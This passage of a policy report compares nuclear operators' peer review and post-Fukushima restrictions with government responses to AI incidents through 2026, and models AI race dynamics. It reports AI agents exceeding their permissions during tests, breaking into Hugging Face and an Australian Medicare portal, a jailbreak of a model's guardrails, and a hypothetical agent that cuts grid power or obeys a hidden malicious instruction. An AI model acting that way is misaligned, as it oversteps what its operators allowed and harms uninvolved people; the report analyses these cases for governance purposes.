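Expelling a member from WANO would be an odd punishment, because its plant would lose access to other operators' experience and would no longer receive visits from their staff, and would probably become more dangerous to everyone else. WANO's board has committed to making sure that no member's plant becomes isolated from the industry.

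### Whether WANO makes plants safer

Felgate claimed that the response to the Fukushima reports had brought significant safety improvements across the industry. Outsiders have little way to check this. Only members can see the results of peer reviews, according to WANO's *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025). The IAEA keeps a database of results from its own plant reviews since 1991 that are no longer restricted, but it shares the database only within the nuclear industry, on request.

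A researcher who could see WANO's ratings could test whether low-rated plants later had more accidents, or whether plants improved faster after a review than before it. Without the ratings, the public evidence is mostly counts of activities such as peer reviews. WANO had completed 500 peer reviews by 2013 and more than 1,000 by 2026. These totals show that members kept to the new schedule reasonably well, but they don't show what members did after the reviews.

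Regulators could claim much of the credit for any improvement since 2011. While WANO was asking operators about blackouts and floods, regulators in Europe and the United States were ordering many of the same companies to buy generators and pumps. People outside a company can't tell whether WANO or a regulator prompted a particular purchase.

The response to the Blayais flood also supports the regulators' side of the argument. Operators in both Europe and Japan knew about the flood, but only the European plants became much better protected. European operators may have found it easier to imagine a flood like the French one at their own plants. Even so, the difference suggests that sharing information achieves little unless someone has the power to make operators act on it.

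WANO's best argument for peer reviews is that people cause most serious accidents. Felgate counted 23 events that had damaged a reactor core and attributed 16 to human error, which peer reviews are best suited to find. Foreign reviewers can also help where the national regulator is weak. Japan's regulator was part of the industry ministry, so TEPCO particularly needed outside criticism, but WANO's reviews had not provided it where it mattered.

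The system also depends on honesty. In February 2012, during refuelling at South Korea's Kori 1 reactor, staff mistakenly cut off grid power. One backup generator failed to start and the other was out of service for maintenance, so the plant had no alternating current for 12 minutes and no cooling for 19. The station manager hid the event from both the regulator and the company's head office, according to Felgate. Less than a year earlier, WANO had asked every plant to check that it could cope with a blackout. The reactor's owner, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, had a representative on the commission that proposed WANO's reforms.

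### Russia's war in Ukraine

Ukraine's nuclear plants had belonged to WANO's Moscow centre since the association began. On 31 March 2022, five weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, WANO's board moved their operator, Energoatom, to the Paris centre, according to Interfax's *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022). The invasion was not the only reason for the move, since Energoatom had signed an agreement in 2019 for Paris to handle its peer reviews from 2022, as World Nuclear News' *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022* reported at the time.

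The closed Chernobyl plant, a separate member, also moved from the Moscow centre to the Paris centre in July. Russian forces had occupied the plant early in the war, and its management complained that the Moscow centre had not condemned Russia's actions, according to Chornobyl NPP's *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* (2022).

Russian forces had also seized Zaporizhzhia, a six-reactor plant in southern Ukraine, which posed a harder problem for WANO. Two of its members, Ukraine's Energoatom and Russia's Rosenergoatom, claimed the right to run the plant. According to World Nuclear News' *Regulators back Ukraine for Zaporizhzhia ownership*, European regulators declared Energoatom the only legitimate licence holder, while Rosenergoatom appointed its own director. WANO's chief executive, Ingemar Engkvist, said in late 2022 that it was practically impossible for his staff to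 visit the plant. WANO also could not negotiate with governments, so it relied on the IAEA to seek a protection zone around the site. It carried out support missions for Energoatom, mostly by video.

Engkvist refused to take sides and stayed in regular contact with both companies. He told World Nuclear News that operators were "hostages of each other". He had seen this himself while helping to manage a group of German and Swedish reactors. His company was about to sign contracts to extend the lives of its German reactors when Fukushima changed everything "overnight".

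WANO's board passed a resolution on the war in Ukraine in October 2022 and proposed an updated one in September 2024. In WANO (2024), the board called military activity near Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant and Russia's Kursk plant an unacceptable risk, but didn't blame either country by name. It promised support to both plants and urged all members to prepare for armed conflict and severe weather.

The OECD, an intergovernmental group of mostly rich countries, suspended Russia from its Nuclear Energy Agency in April 2022, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia's membership in OECD Nuclear Energy Agency suspended*. But in 2026 WANO still had its Moscow centre, and the head of Rosenergoatom sat on its governing board, according to WANO's *Governance and structure*.

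WANO's neutrality follows from its founding purpose, since cutting off Russia would leave Russian reactors with fewer outsiders watching them. The policy is hard on Ukrainian operators, who have to share an association with the company that claims one of their plants. WANO has kept both as members, but it has not been able to remove the danger at Zaporizhzhia, which comes from an army rather than poor operating practice.

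### What WANO's leaders plan now

By 2022 Engkvist thought the new schedule, with a review every four years and a follow-up after two, was still too slow to show WANO whether a plant's repairs were working. In 2019 members had launched Action for Excellence, an initiative to keep WANO in closer touch with each plant. Its main product is a monitoring system covering more than 400 reactors.

WANO now collects data on about 60 indicators from each reactor every three months, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*. WANO chose the indicators by using machine learning to search its old review reports for early signs of trouble. A growing maintenance backlog, for example, may show that a plant is declining before anything breaks. WANO then decides how much attention each plant needs based on its performance.

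This should catch a gradual decline much sooner than a visit every four years would. It is less suited to a danger like the one at Fukushima, where the plant would have been too low for the tsunami even with a perfect maintenance record. The figures also cover only what plants record and report.

WANO is adapting to growth in Asia too. It considered a fifth regional centre in Beijing as early as 2015 and later chose Shanghai, where it has a support centre but not yet a full regional one. WANO's new chairman, José Gago, says in World Nuclear News' *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows* that he wants to give more attention to countries and companies new to nuclear power. About 60 of the reactors in WANO's membership were under construction. At the end of WANO's general meeting in autumn 2026, its chief executive, Naoki Chigusa, said that successful expansion would depend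 on learning faster and working together more closely, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO stresses importance of collaboration for nuclear growth* (2026).

Gago does not expect WANO to take a higher public profile, though he is sure that members will debate the question again.

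## 2023 to 2026: whom governments restricted after AI incidents in other countries

No AI incident up to December 2026 harmed uninvolved companies nearly as much as Fukushima harmed German nuclear operators. Governments that limited the use of an AI model nearly always limited the one that had worried them, and usually relented within weeks. Other developers (companies that train advanced AI models) mostly faced questions. The clearest exception is an EU ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent, which followed a scandal over one chatbot but applies to every company. Australia was also preparing a much broader law after software run by the American developer OpenAI got into a government health website.

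None of these incidents was a disaster, and few happened only abroad. A reactor is in one country, but people almost everywhere can use the same chatbot, so governments were often responding to something that affected their own citizens. Their decisions are therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to an accident that harmed only people in other countries.

### ChatGPT in Italy

In March 2023 a fault in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. At the end of the month Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It cited the leak, but also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding an age check, clearer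 privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

Regulators in Canada, France, Spain and elsewhere opened inquiries into ChatGPT but did not suspend it. Italians could still use Microsoft's Bing, whose chatbot ran on OpenAI's technology, because the order concerned OpenAI's handling of data, not the model. In June Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot, Bard, after the Irish data protection authority said it had not received enough information. Bard launched a month later. The dispute over ChatGPT may have made regulators more alert, but Google had its own duties under the same law, so the delay is not good evidence that OpenAI's trouble had spread to Google.

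### DeepSeek's data

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a powerful and very cheap model in January 2025. Within days, governments were asking what happened to the data users typed into its app, which DeepSeek stored in China. On 30 January, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. South Korea's privacy regulator had new downloads of the app suspended from 15 February to 28 April, but existing users could keep using it. Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices on security grounds and set no end date.

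These three governments restricted DeepSeek although there had been no accident. They objected to its data practices and to the country it came from. The second objection applied to every Chinese developer, but the decisions named only DeepSeek. After Chernobyl, the EU had treated all reactors of two Soviet designs alike. DeepSeek's Chinese competitors avoided similar treatment, perhaps because far fewer people outside China were using their products.

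### Grok and the European ban

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. Most of the victims were women, and some were children. Grok's developer, xAI, is American, but the victims lived in many countries.

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so on 11 January. Both restored access after X promised safeguards, Malaysia later that month and Indonesia at the start of February. Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission opened investigations into X. All of these measures targeted the company at fault.

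The EU then went further by banning tools for making sexual images without consent. In November 2025, the Commission had proposed amendments to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, mostly to delay and simplify its rules. The proposal did not include the ban. Lawmakers added it in spring 2026, after the scandal, and it has applied across the EU since 2 December 2026.

Grok very likely triggered the ban, which was missing from the November proposal and whose supporters in parliament cited Grok. But specialised "nudify" apps had existed for years, and campaigners had long wanted governments to outlaw them. Lawmakers could also act within months because a bill was already going through parliament. Similarly, after Fukushima, opponents of nuclear power had the most success where a legal route was already open.

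This is the only case here in which misuse of one developer's product led to a binding rule for all developers. The rule is narrow, so a developer whose model already refuses to make such images loses very little, whereas German operators had to close even sound reactors.

### Washington restricts Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government took its most forceful action against a developer up to then, before anyone had reported an attack. Anthropic, an American company, had just released Fable 5, a public version of its most advanced model, Mythos 5. Mythos is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, so Fable came with guardrails that blocked requests on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology.

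The government said a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, a way around those guardrails. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*, identifies the partner as Amazon. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was simple and that other publicly available models had similar weaknesses.

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter under its export control powers. According to Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, the company needed permission before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic disabled both models for its customers, including Americans.

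The department let some approved organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. The department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*.

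The government left other models on the market, though it had reason to restrict them too if Anthropic was right that they had the same weakness. Officials may have thought that a jailbreak mattered less in a weaker model because a user who got past its guardrails could do less with it. That would be like treating a nuclear danger as specific to one very powerful reactor design.

### Pressure on OpenAI

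OpenAI had no part in Anthropic's jailbreak, but the government soon limited OpenAI's next model too. In late June the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to only a few partners that the administration had approved. The company agreed, but said it did not "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default".

It is hard to say that the intervention against Anthropic caused the request to OpenAI, because fear of cyberattacks lay behind both, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. The White House was worried about what GPT-5.6 itself could do, and officials might have made the same request if Fable had never existed. Still, Ghaffary and Eastland say that the decision on Anthropic reverberated across the industry. It probably made OpenAI more willing to agree, because the company had just seen what the government could do to a developer with a letter.

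Both restrictions had ended by 30 July. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) notes that officials and companies had settled both through informal negotiation, and calls the approach improvised. He wants Congress to replace it with a government-supervised industry body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Its rules would bind every developer of the most advanced models.

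Several developers also wanted formal rules. Within about five weeks that summer, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a plan for outside testing of the most powerful models. They disagreed about whether a government agency should make the final decision. A developer could reasonably prefer a known procedure to a private letter forcing it to switch off its best product overnight. Critics said large companies were helping to write rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

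The American intervention, though forceful, is little evidence about whether an AI incident in one country hurts developers in another. The US government restricted two American companies, and the people abroad who lost out were their customers. In the accounts of the two restrictions, no foreign government limited a model in response.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, an American company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been testing the models as agents, able to carry out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. Nobody at OpenAI had asked for the attack. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still considered it the most serious example of unexpected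 behaviour the company had seen.

Anthropic also admitted that its models had attacked other organisations during tests. So although it had nothing to do with the attack on Hugging Face, it was not blameless when the inquiries followed.

The attack is the closest thing in these years to an accident abroad, at least from Europe. An American developer's agents had broken into an American company. On 29 August the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models, sent out its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, there were two sets:

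- One set asked developers how they kept their models secure, how they monitored them after release and whether outsiders evaluated them. The Commission did not publish the names of the companies that received it.
- The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. It was about copyright.

The Commission sent the copyright requests to more than 30 companies, but some news reports combined the two sets of requests and gave the impression that it had questioned that many companies about cyberattacks. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, later named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. She also said similar requests had gone to several Chinese companies, according to Таралеж's *ЕС търси информация от OpenAI и Antropik за скорошни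 кибератаки*, though it is unclear from the report which set those companies received.

Such a request is legally binding, and a company that gives false or incomplete answers can be fined. If the answers are not good enough, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of a model. A developer with inadequate safeguards risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the request does not stop a company from selling anything. The nuclear stress tests also began with questions to every operator and only later led to expensive upgrades.

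The attack may not have prompted the security requests. The AI Office had gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, less than four weeks earlier, and would probably have questioned the leading developers at some point anyway. However, Virkkunen did connect the subject with recent events, saying that the risks were mainly in cybersecurity for now and that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

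### The American consumer investigation

On 30 September the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. The investigation also covered METR, a research organisation that tests developers' models and had reported on the Hugging Face attack, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026).

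The attack may not have prompted the FTC's investigation. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* dates the start to the summer, Capelouto and Gold say only that it was earlier in the year, and other press reports said the investigation had been under way for months. By any of these accounts, the FTC could have started before OpenAI disclosed its role in July.

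In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. It planned to send demands to other AI companies later, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, so the investigation formally covered the whole industry but began with the two companies that had reported attacks. The day before the news of the subpoenas, the attorneys general of eight states sued only OpenAI, for breaking consumer protection laws.

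The FTC confirmed the investigation but did not say whether it had found any violation. Answering subpoenas takes money and management time, but a company can keep training and selling models in the meantime. At the end of September, OpenAI voluntarily delayed its newest model over safety concerns.

### An OpenAI agent in an Australian health portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an online portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved data that was not public. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model and had asked the agent to research medical spending. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. Accounts give the date as 18 or 19 June, probably because of the time difference between the United States and Australia.

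The delay in reporting it caused as much anger as the break-in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, found in a review of past training and tests |
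| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, keeps for tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff at the agency see the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |

Australia's government therefore learned of the incident nearly three months after it happened, and only because OpenAI reported it. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the agency might otherwise never have discovered it. He apologised and said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that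 its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state websites. It had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

As part of its own investigation, OpenAI was also spending more than 500,000 US dollars a day to search old records for similar cases, using about 7,000 specialised processors. That is about 15 million dollars a month, not counting the value of other work the processors might have done.

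Members of parliament questioned Anthropic at the same hearing. Its head of safeguards said the company had found no case involving an Australian government website. The questioning resembled asking a nuclear operator to explain another operator's meltdown, except that Anthropic's agents had attacked organisations elsewhere, so the committee had other reasons to question the company.

### Australia's plan for every developer

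OpenAI is not expected to face any penalty in Australia. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the incident as minor. But his government now wants to regulate every company that has one of the most advanced ("frontier") models.

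On 12 October the parliamentary committee sent Albanese its early advice. It wanted independent experts stationed inside leading AI companies to report on safety, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted security agencies to get early access to new models trained in Australia.

The government announced its plan on 10 November. To operate in Australia, frontier companies would have to keep their models secure, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, publish their safety policies and report incidents quickly. A new regulator could impose significant penalties. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement contained no draft law, start date or definition of a frontier company.

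The same day, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. Officials will also consider a new criminal offence for a company that fails to prevent its AI from breaking the law. The government expects to introduce legislation in 2027.

Here the firm at fault goes unpunished, while competitors that had nothing to do with the portal would face new duties. The European stress tests likewise put costs on operators with clean records, but the Australian duties are still only a proposal, and they follow an incident in Australia itself.

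The incident also explains only part of the plan, because some rules were coming anyway. In July, two months before OpenAI's email, the government promised a set of national standards for AI in the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*. Parliament set up its committee in August. The public was also wary of AI, with 44 percent of Australians seeing it as a risk and 17 percent as an opportunity in an August survey, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The break-in probably made the rules stricter and safety a higher priority.

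OpenAI told the hearing that it would support compulsory incident reporting. This is a smaller concession than it might seem, because OpenAI had already promised to notify people immediately and a law would hold its competitors to the same standard.

The committee's final report, published around the start of December, contains 46 recommendations. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), they include giving evaluators "employee-like access" to a developer's systems and limiting the use of companies' own incident reports to penalise them. Regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties. The World Association of Nuclear Operators keeps its reviews confidential for a similar reason, but the Australian proposal would at least give the information to someone with power over the company.

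In November, a British parliamentary committee asked for a regulator with even stronger powers, including to pause risky training, delay a model's release or suspend a service, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. These powers would cover developers whether or not they had caused an incident. Like the Australian committee's report, the proposal is advice to the government and does not bind any company.

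### Limits and inquiries compared

In the table, an uninvolved developer is one that had no part in the incident or concern named in the same row.

| Incident or concern | Who acted | What they did | How long it lasted | Uninvolved developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's handling of data, 2023 | Italy | Binding order to OpenAI | About 4 weeks | Not restricted |
| DeepSeek's handling of data, 2025 | South Korea | New downloads suspended | About 10 weeks | Not restricted |
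| DeepSeek and security, 2025 | Australia | Ban on government devices | No end date | Not restricted |
| Sexualised images made with Grok, 2026 | Indonesia and Malaysia | Grok blocked | Up to about 3 weeks | Not restricted |
| The same images, and "nudify" apps | EU | Law against such tools | Since 2 December 2026 | Restricted, but narrowly |
| Jailbreak of Fable 5, June 2026 | United States | Export control on Anthropic | 18 days | Models already on sale not restricted |
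| Cyber abilities of GPT-5.6, June 2026 | United States | Informal request to OpenAI | About 5 weeks at most | Not restricted |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | EU | Binding requests for information | From 29 August 2026 | Questioned, not restricted |
| Risks to consumers, 2026 | US Federal Trade Commission | Investigation and subpoenas | Public since 30 September 2026 | Demands planned, no restriction |
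| Australian Medicare portal, June 2026 | Australia | Inquiries, then a plan for a law | No start date | Would be bound by the law |

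## Would an AI disaster in one country restrict developers in others?

None of the AI incidents between 2023 and 2026 was a disaster, so it is still unclear what governments would do if an AI system killed many people. Some writers expect a backlash against the whole industry, like the one after Three Mile Island or Chernobyl. In a recent economic model, even a disaster does not slow countries that are racing one another. Both outcomes could occur, in different countries, because a country outside the race gives up less by restricting AI than one that hopes to win.

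### Warnings of a backlash

In a 2025 essay, the American research centre CNAS warns that one large AI disaster, for example in critical infrastructure or biotechnology, could undermine public trust and stall innovation, much as a backlash derailed the nuclear industry after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. CNAS also fears that the United States would then fall behind its competitors. That could only happen if other countries kept developing AI, so the warning is about a backlash at home more than one that crosses borders.

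Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026) argues that the largest AI companies increasingly understand that they are "hostages of one another". He fears that an AI system could shut down an electricity grid or a municipal water supply, or misdiagnose patients on a large scale. The phrase recalls Rees's book on American nuclear operators, but Bhardwaj also uses it for a different problem. He argues that a reckless developer pressures its rivals to follow, and that they may treat its release of a dangerous model as permission to release their own. This pressure makes a disaster more likely, but it doesn't determine which developers would face the consequences.

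In the Los Angeles Times article *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), a member of the advisory board of INPO, the American nuclear operators' safety body, draws on Three Mile Island and urges the big AI companies to build their own oversight body.

AI incidents have not caused a comparable backlash so far. According to an analysis in *Foreign Affairs*, reported by the Romanian outlet Digi24 in *Norocul se poate epuiza*, they are remote from most people's daily lives and have not yet caused large-scale harm, so individually they are unlikely to create the lasting political pressure that long-term oversight needs. An AI disaster that killed many people would remove both obstacles to that pressure.

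Even then, the pressure might not last. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) discusses work on the years just after the atomic bombings of Japan, when governments seriously considered giving an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities. The idea failed as the Cold War began. A shock can briefly win support for drastic proposals, but they have to become law before that support fades.

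### Whether developers would police one another

A developer that expects a backlash has a reason to worry about its competitors' safety. Trout still expects developers to take less care than would be best for everyone, because they face the same free-rider problem as nuclear operators. Competition can make this problem worse, because cutting corners saves time, and a developer doesn't fall behind its rivals if a loss hits them all equally. In the worst case, Trout expects an "AI winter", in which the industry shrinks or collapses and consumers lose the benefits of AI for a generation.

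Trout also describes a danger that would remain even if every developer put the public first. If each of ten developers has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases such a system is about 40 percent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because the outcome depends on whichever developer is most mistaken. Developers could reduce the risk by sharing what they know before a release.

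Several AI companies already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) studies similar groups in aviation and nuclear power and draws four lessons from each industry. It concludes that voluntary groups can reduce AI risks by using the companies' own expertise, without burdening them too heavily, but it addresses two of its seven recommendations to national regulators.

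The nuclear record supports giving regulators a role. Trout cites a case from Rees's book in which INPO passed damaging information about a plant's owner to the federal regulator, and the owner's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. The Frontier Model Forum has no comparable regulator, and Trout thinks it is still very far from resembling INPO. Competition law also makes it risky for rivals to coordinate.

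Finding reviewers would be harder too. Nuclear operators lent staff to inspect one another's plants, but the Los Angeles Times writer expects few AI companies to lend key employees or risk their trade secrets. The writer suggests hiring engineers who are worried about AI safety and paying them well enough to stay. That could work within one country, but a body that included both American and Chinese developers would also need a high degree of trust. Hatz cites research on American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that sharing complex safety technology requires such trust because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

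### How the cost of a disaster can cancel out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) makes the most precise argument against expecting restraint. Tan models a race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work that people can. The two players are sovereign states, which he compares to the United States and China. The first to deploy its system becomes the leader, and the other becomes the follower.

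If the system is safe, which has probability π, it is worth V. The follower gets a share S of that value and the leader gets the rest. If the system is unsafe, both players suffer damage D. The leader also pays an investment cost, I. Their expected payoffs are:

leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

A player prefers to lead when the first payoff is larger than the second. The expected damage, (1 − π)D, appears in both, so it disappears when one is subtracted from the other:

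leader − follower = (1 − 2S)πV − I

So the decision to go first doesn't depend on D. Suppose the system is worth 30, costs 10 and has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and the follower gets nothing.

| Damage to each player if the system is unsafe | Leader expects | Follower expects | Advantage of leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −26 | −40 | 14 |
| 2,000 | −386 | −400 | 14 |

The leader expects to lose in both rows, but it would lose more as the follower. With damage of 200, a player has a reason to go first once the system is worth more than 12.5, but it can expect a gain only if the system is worth more than 62.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the damage rises to 2,000, the region runs from 12.5 to 512.5.

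Tan applies this to "warning shots", which are disasters that the world survives. Some people hope that one would be a "Chernobyl moment" for AI. It might convince both players that D is larger than they had thought, but in the model this would not make either of them wait.

An AI disaster could speed developers up if each trusts its own system more than its rival's. Suppose a developer thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 78 percent chance. If an unsafe system would cause damage of 200, the developer would go first once its system was worth 7.5, rather than the 12.5 required if it thought both systems were equally safe. If a disaster convinced it that the damage would be 400, the threshold would fall to 2.5, because letting the rival go first would seem more dangerous.

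Tan thinks a disaster could still help if it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by making a company deposit money that it forfeits if it deploys a system without independent safety certification. Only the leader would pay this penalty, so it would not cancel out. In Tan's model the ideal penalty is twice the damage, D, because two players suffer it. He accepts that nobody could deposit enough to cover global ruin, but a smaller sum would still discourage the leader somewhat. Governments could also make the winner share its gains. In the example with damage of 200, removing the incentive to deploy too early would require giving the follower about 44 percent of the system's value.

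### When the cost does not cancel out

The cancellation depends on treating the rival's deployment as certain. If both players held back, neither would gain or lose anything, which is better than leading and expecting to lose 26. Abraham, Kavner and Moon found earlier that mutual restraint can be stable if the damage is large enough. Tan replies that they describe a choice made before the race begins, whereas his players are already racing.

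That reply matters less if a player is unsure what its rival will do. In the example, waiting means an expected loss of 40 if the rival deploys and nothing if it doesn't, so leading is better only if the player thinks its rival is more than 65 percent likely to deploy. With damage of 2,000, the threshold rises to 96.5 percent. A larger disaster therefore discourages a player from leading unless it is certain its rival will deploy. Reliable inspections could thus do more than the basic model implies, and Tan expects them to calm the race while both players are still far from success.

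Another assumption is that a disaster hurts both players equally. This may be reasonable for human extinction, but it doesn't fit accidents like those nuclear operators faced. Fukushima cost TEPCO far more than it cost any German company, and governments have mostly restricted the AI developer that worried them. A loss that falls on the company at fault works like Tan's penalty and gives that company a reason to wait. If governments instead restricted every developer equally after an accident, the extra loss would cancel out just as D does, so the restrictions would hurt uninvolved companies without making any developer more cautious about going first.

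The model also assumes that the follower gets almost nothing. That could be true of a system that gives its owner military and economic dominance, the case Tan has in mind. But it describes the AI market in 2026 poorly, because several developers sell competing models and customers can switch between them. If the follower gets half the value, the advantage of going first disappears.

Tan's model therefore gives a reason why the United States and China might not restrain their own developers after a disaster. It applies less to Europe, because a government that does not expect to win the race has little to lose by leaving it. Europe can also keep a dangerous system away from its own power grid, even though it cannot stop the system from operating elsewhere.

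### Reactors and AI models compared

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has far more uses than nuclear weapons, is harder to detect and changes much faster. Private companies also play a larger part in developing it, and people disagree more about its risks. Hatz still defends the comparison, partly because finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful in itself. Most of the 43 works concern weapons, treaties and rivalry between states. Those that draw on nuclear power mainly deal with safety regulation inside one country, so they largely don't examine how restrictions spread across borders.

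Restrictions may spread differently after an AI disaster than after a nuclear accident, partly because of location. A reactor stands in the country whose government can close it, whereas a developer can serve a model from data centres abroad. A government can block a foreign model or fine its developer, but it can't inspect the developer's offices as easily as a domestic plant. It may also have no power over models that anyone can download, since users can keep running their own copies.

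The developer's home government, however, can affect customers everywhere. *Kicking down the AI ladder*, a New Indian Express editorial on the American export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, describes the episode as "what an effective veto looks like". It urges India to make itself indispensable to the AI supply chain so that other countries cannot ignore India's interests. A foreign customer worried about such a veto might avoid every American developer, including those that no government has restricted. Nuclear operators hardly faced this problem, because they sold most of their electricity at home or to neighbouring countries.

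AI developers can also gain from a rival's accident, which nuclear operators seldom could. Suppose four developers each sell 10 billion euros' worth of AI a year in Europe, and regulators shut one of them out. If three quarters of its sales go to the other three, each now sells 12.5 billion. They would end up worse off only if the backlash cut Europe's remaining spending on AI by more than a fifth. A developer in this position might even encourage investigators to look closely at its rival. After the Three Mile Island accident, by contrast, nuclear companies pressed the reactor's owner and manufacturer to settle their lawsuit quietly.

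AI models are harder to tell apart than nuclear reactors. An engineer could explain that a French reactor, unlike Chernobyl's, had no graphite, and the EU relied on such differences when it chose which Soviet-designed reactors had to close. Most advanced AI models look alike to an outsider, and developers keep many details of how their models work secret. After a disaster, other developers would struggle to prove that their models did not have the same fault.

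AI companies, however, are easy to tell apart. Few German voters in 2011 had an opinion about TEPCO, so they judged nuclear power as a whole. Many people now know several AI products by name and can blame one without blaming the others. This may help explain why governments have restricted single developers even when other models had similar weaknesses, as Anthropic said was true of the jailbreak of its model.

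AI restrictions are also easier to impose and lift than a nuclear phase-out. Germany had to replace reactors that supplied about a quarter of its electricity, and their owners could not easily reopen them. Italy went without ChatGPT for about four weeks, and OpenAI could then simply switch it back on. Restrictions will become harder to impose as businesses and public services hand more of their work to AI, because blocking a model will then interrupt that work. A country competing to lead in AI could see even a short pause as harmful if its rivals keep going.

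### An invented blackout in Europe

Suppose in January 2028 an AI agent made by an American developer is helping a European grid company schedule repairs. It switches off several high-voltage lines it has no permission to control. The rest of the grid overloads, and millions of people in four countries lose power for three days. About 400 of them die. Another American developer, a Chinese one and a European one were not involved.

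After Fukushima, German voters were reacting to harm in Japan, and their government could close reactors at home. In this scenario, the harm is in Europe and the developer is abroad. European restrictions would be a response to European deaths, so the closest parallel to Germany's phase-out would be the United States or China restricting its own developers.

The effect on other developers would depend largely on the cause. If the developer responsible had skipped a safety test that its competitors always carry out, those competitors could argue that it alone was at fault. If the agent had obeyed a malicious instruction hidden in a document, every developer would have to answer for the same weakness, because AI agents in general are vulnerable to such instructions. The station blackout at Fukushima had a similar effect in 2011, because regulators could ask the operator of any reactor whether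 the plant could withstand a loss of all AC power.

### What the EU could do

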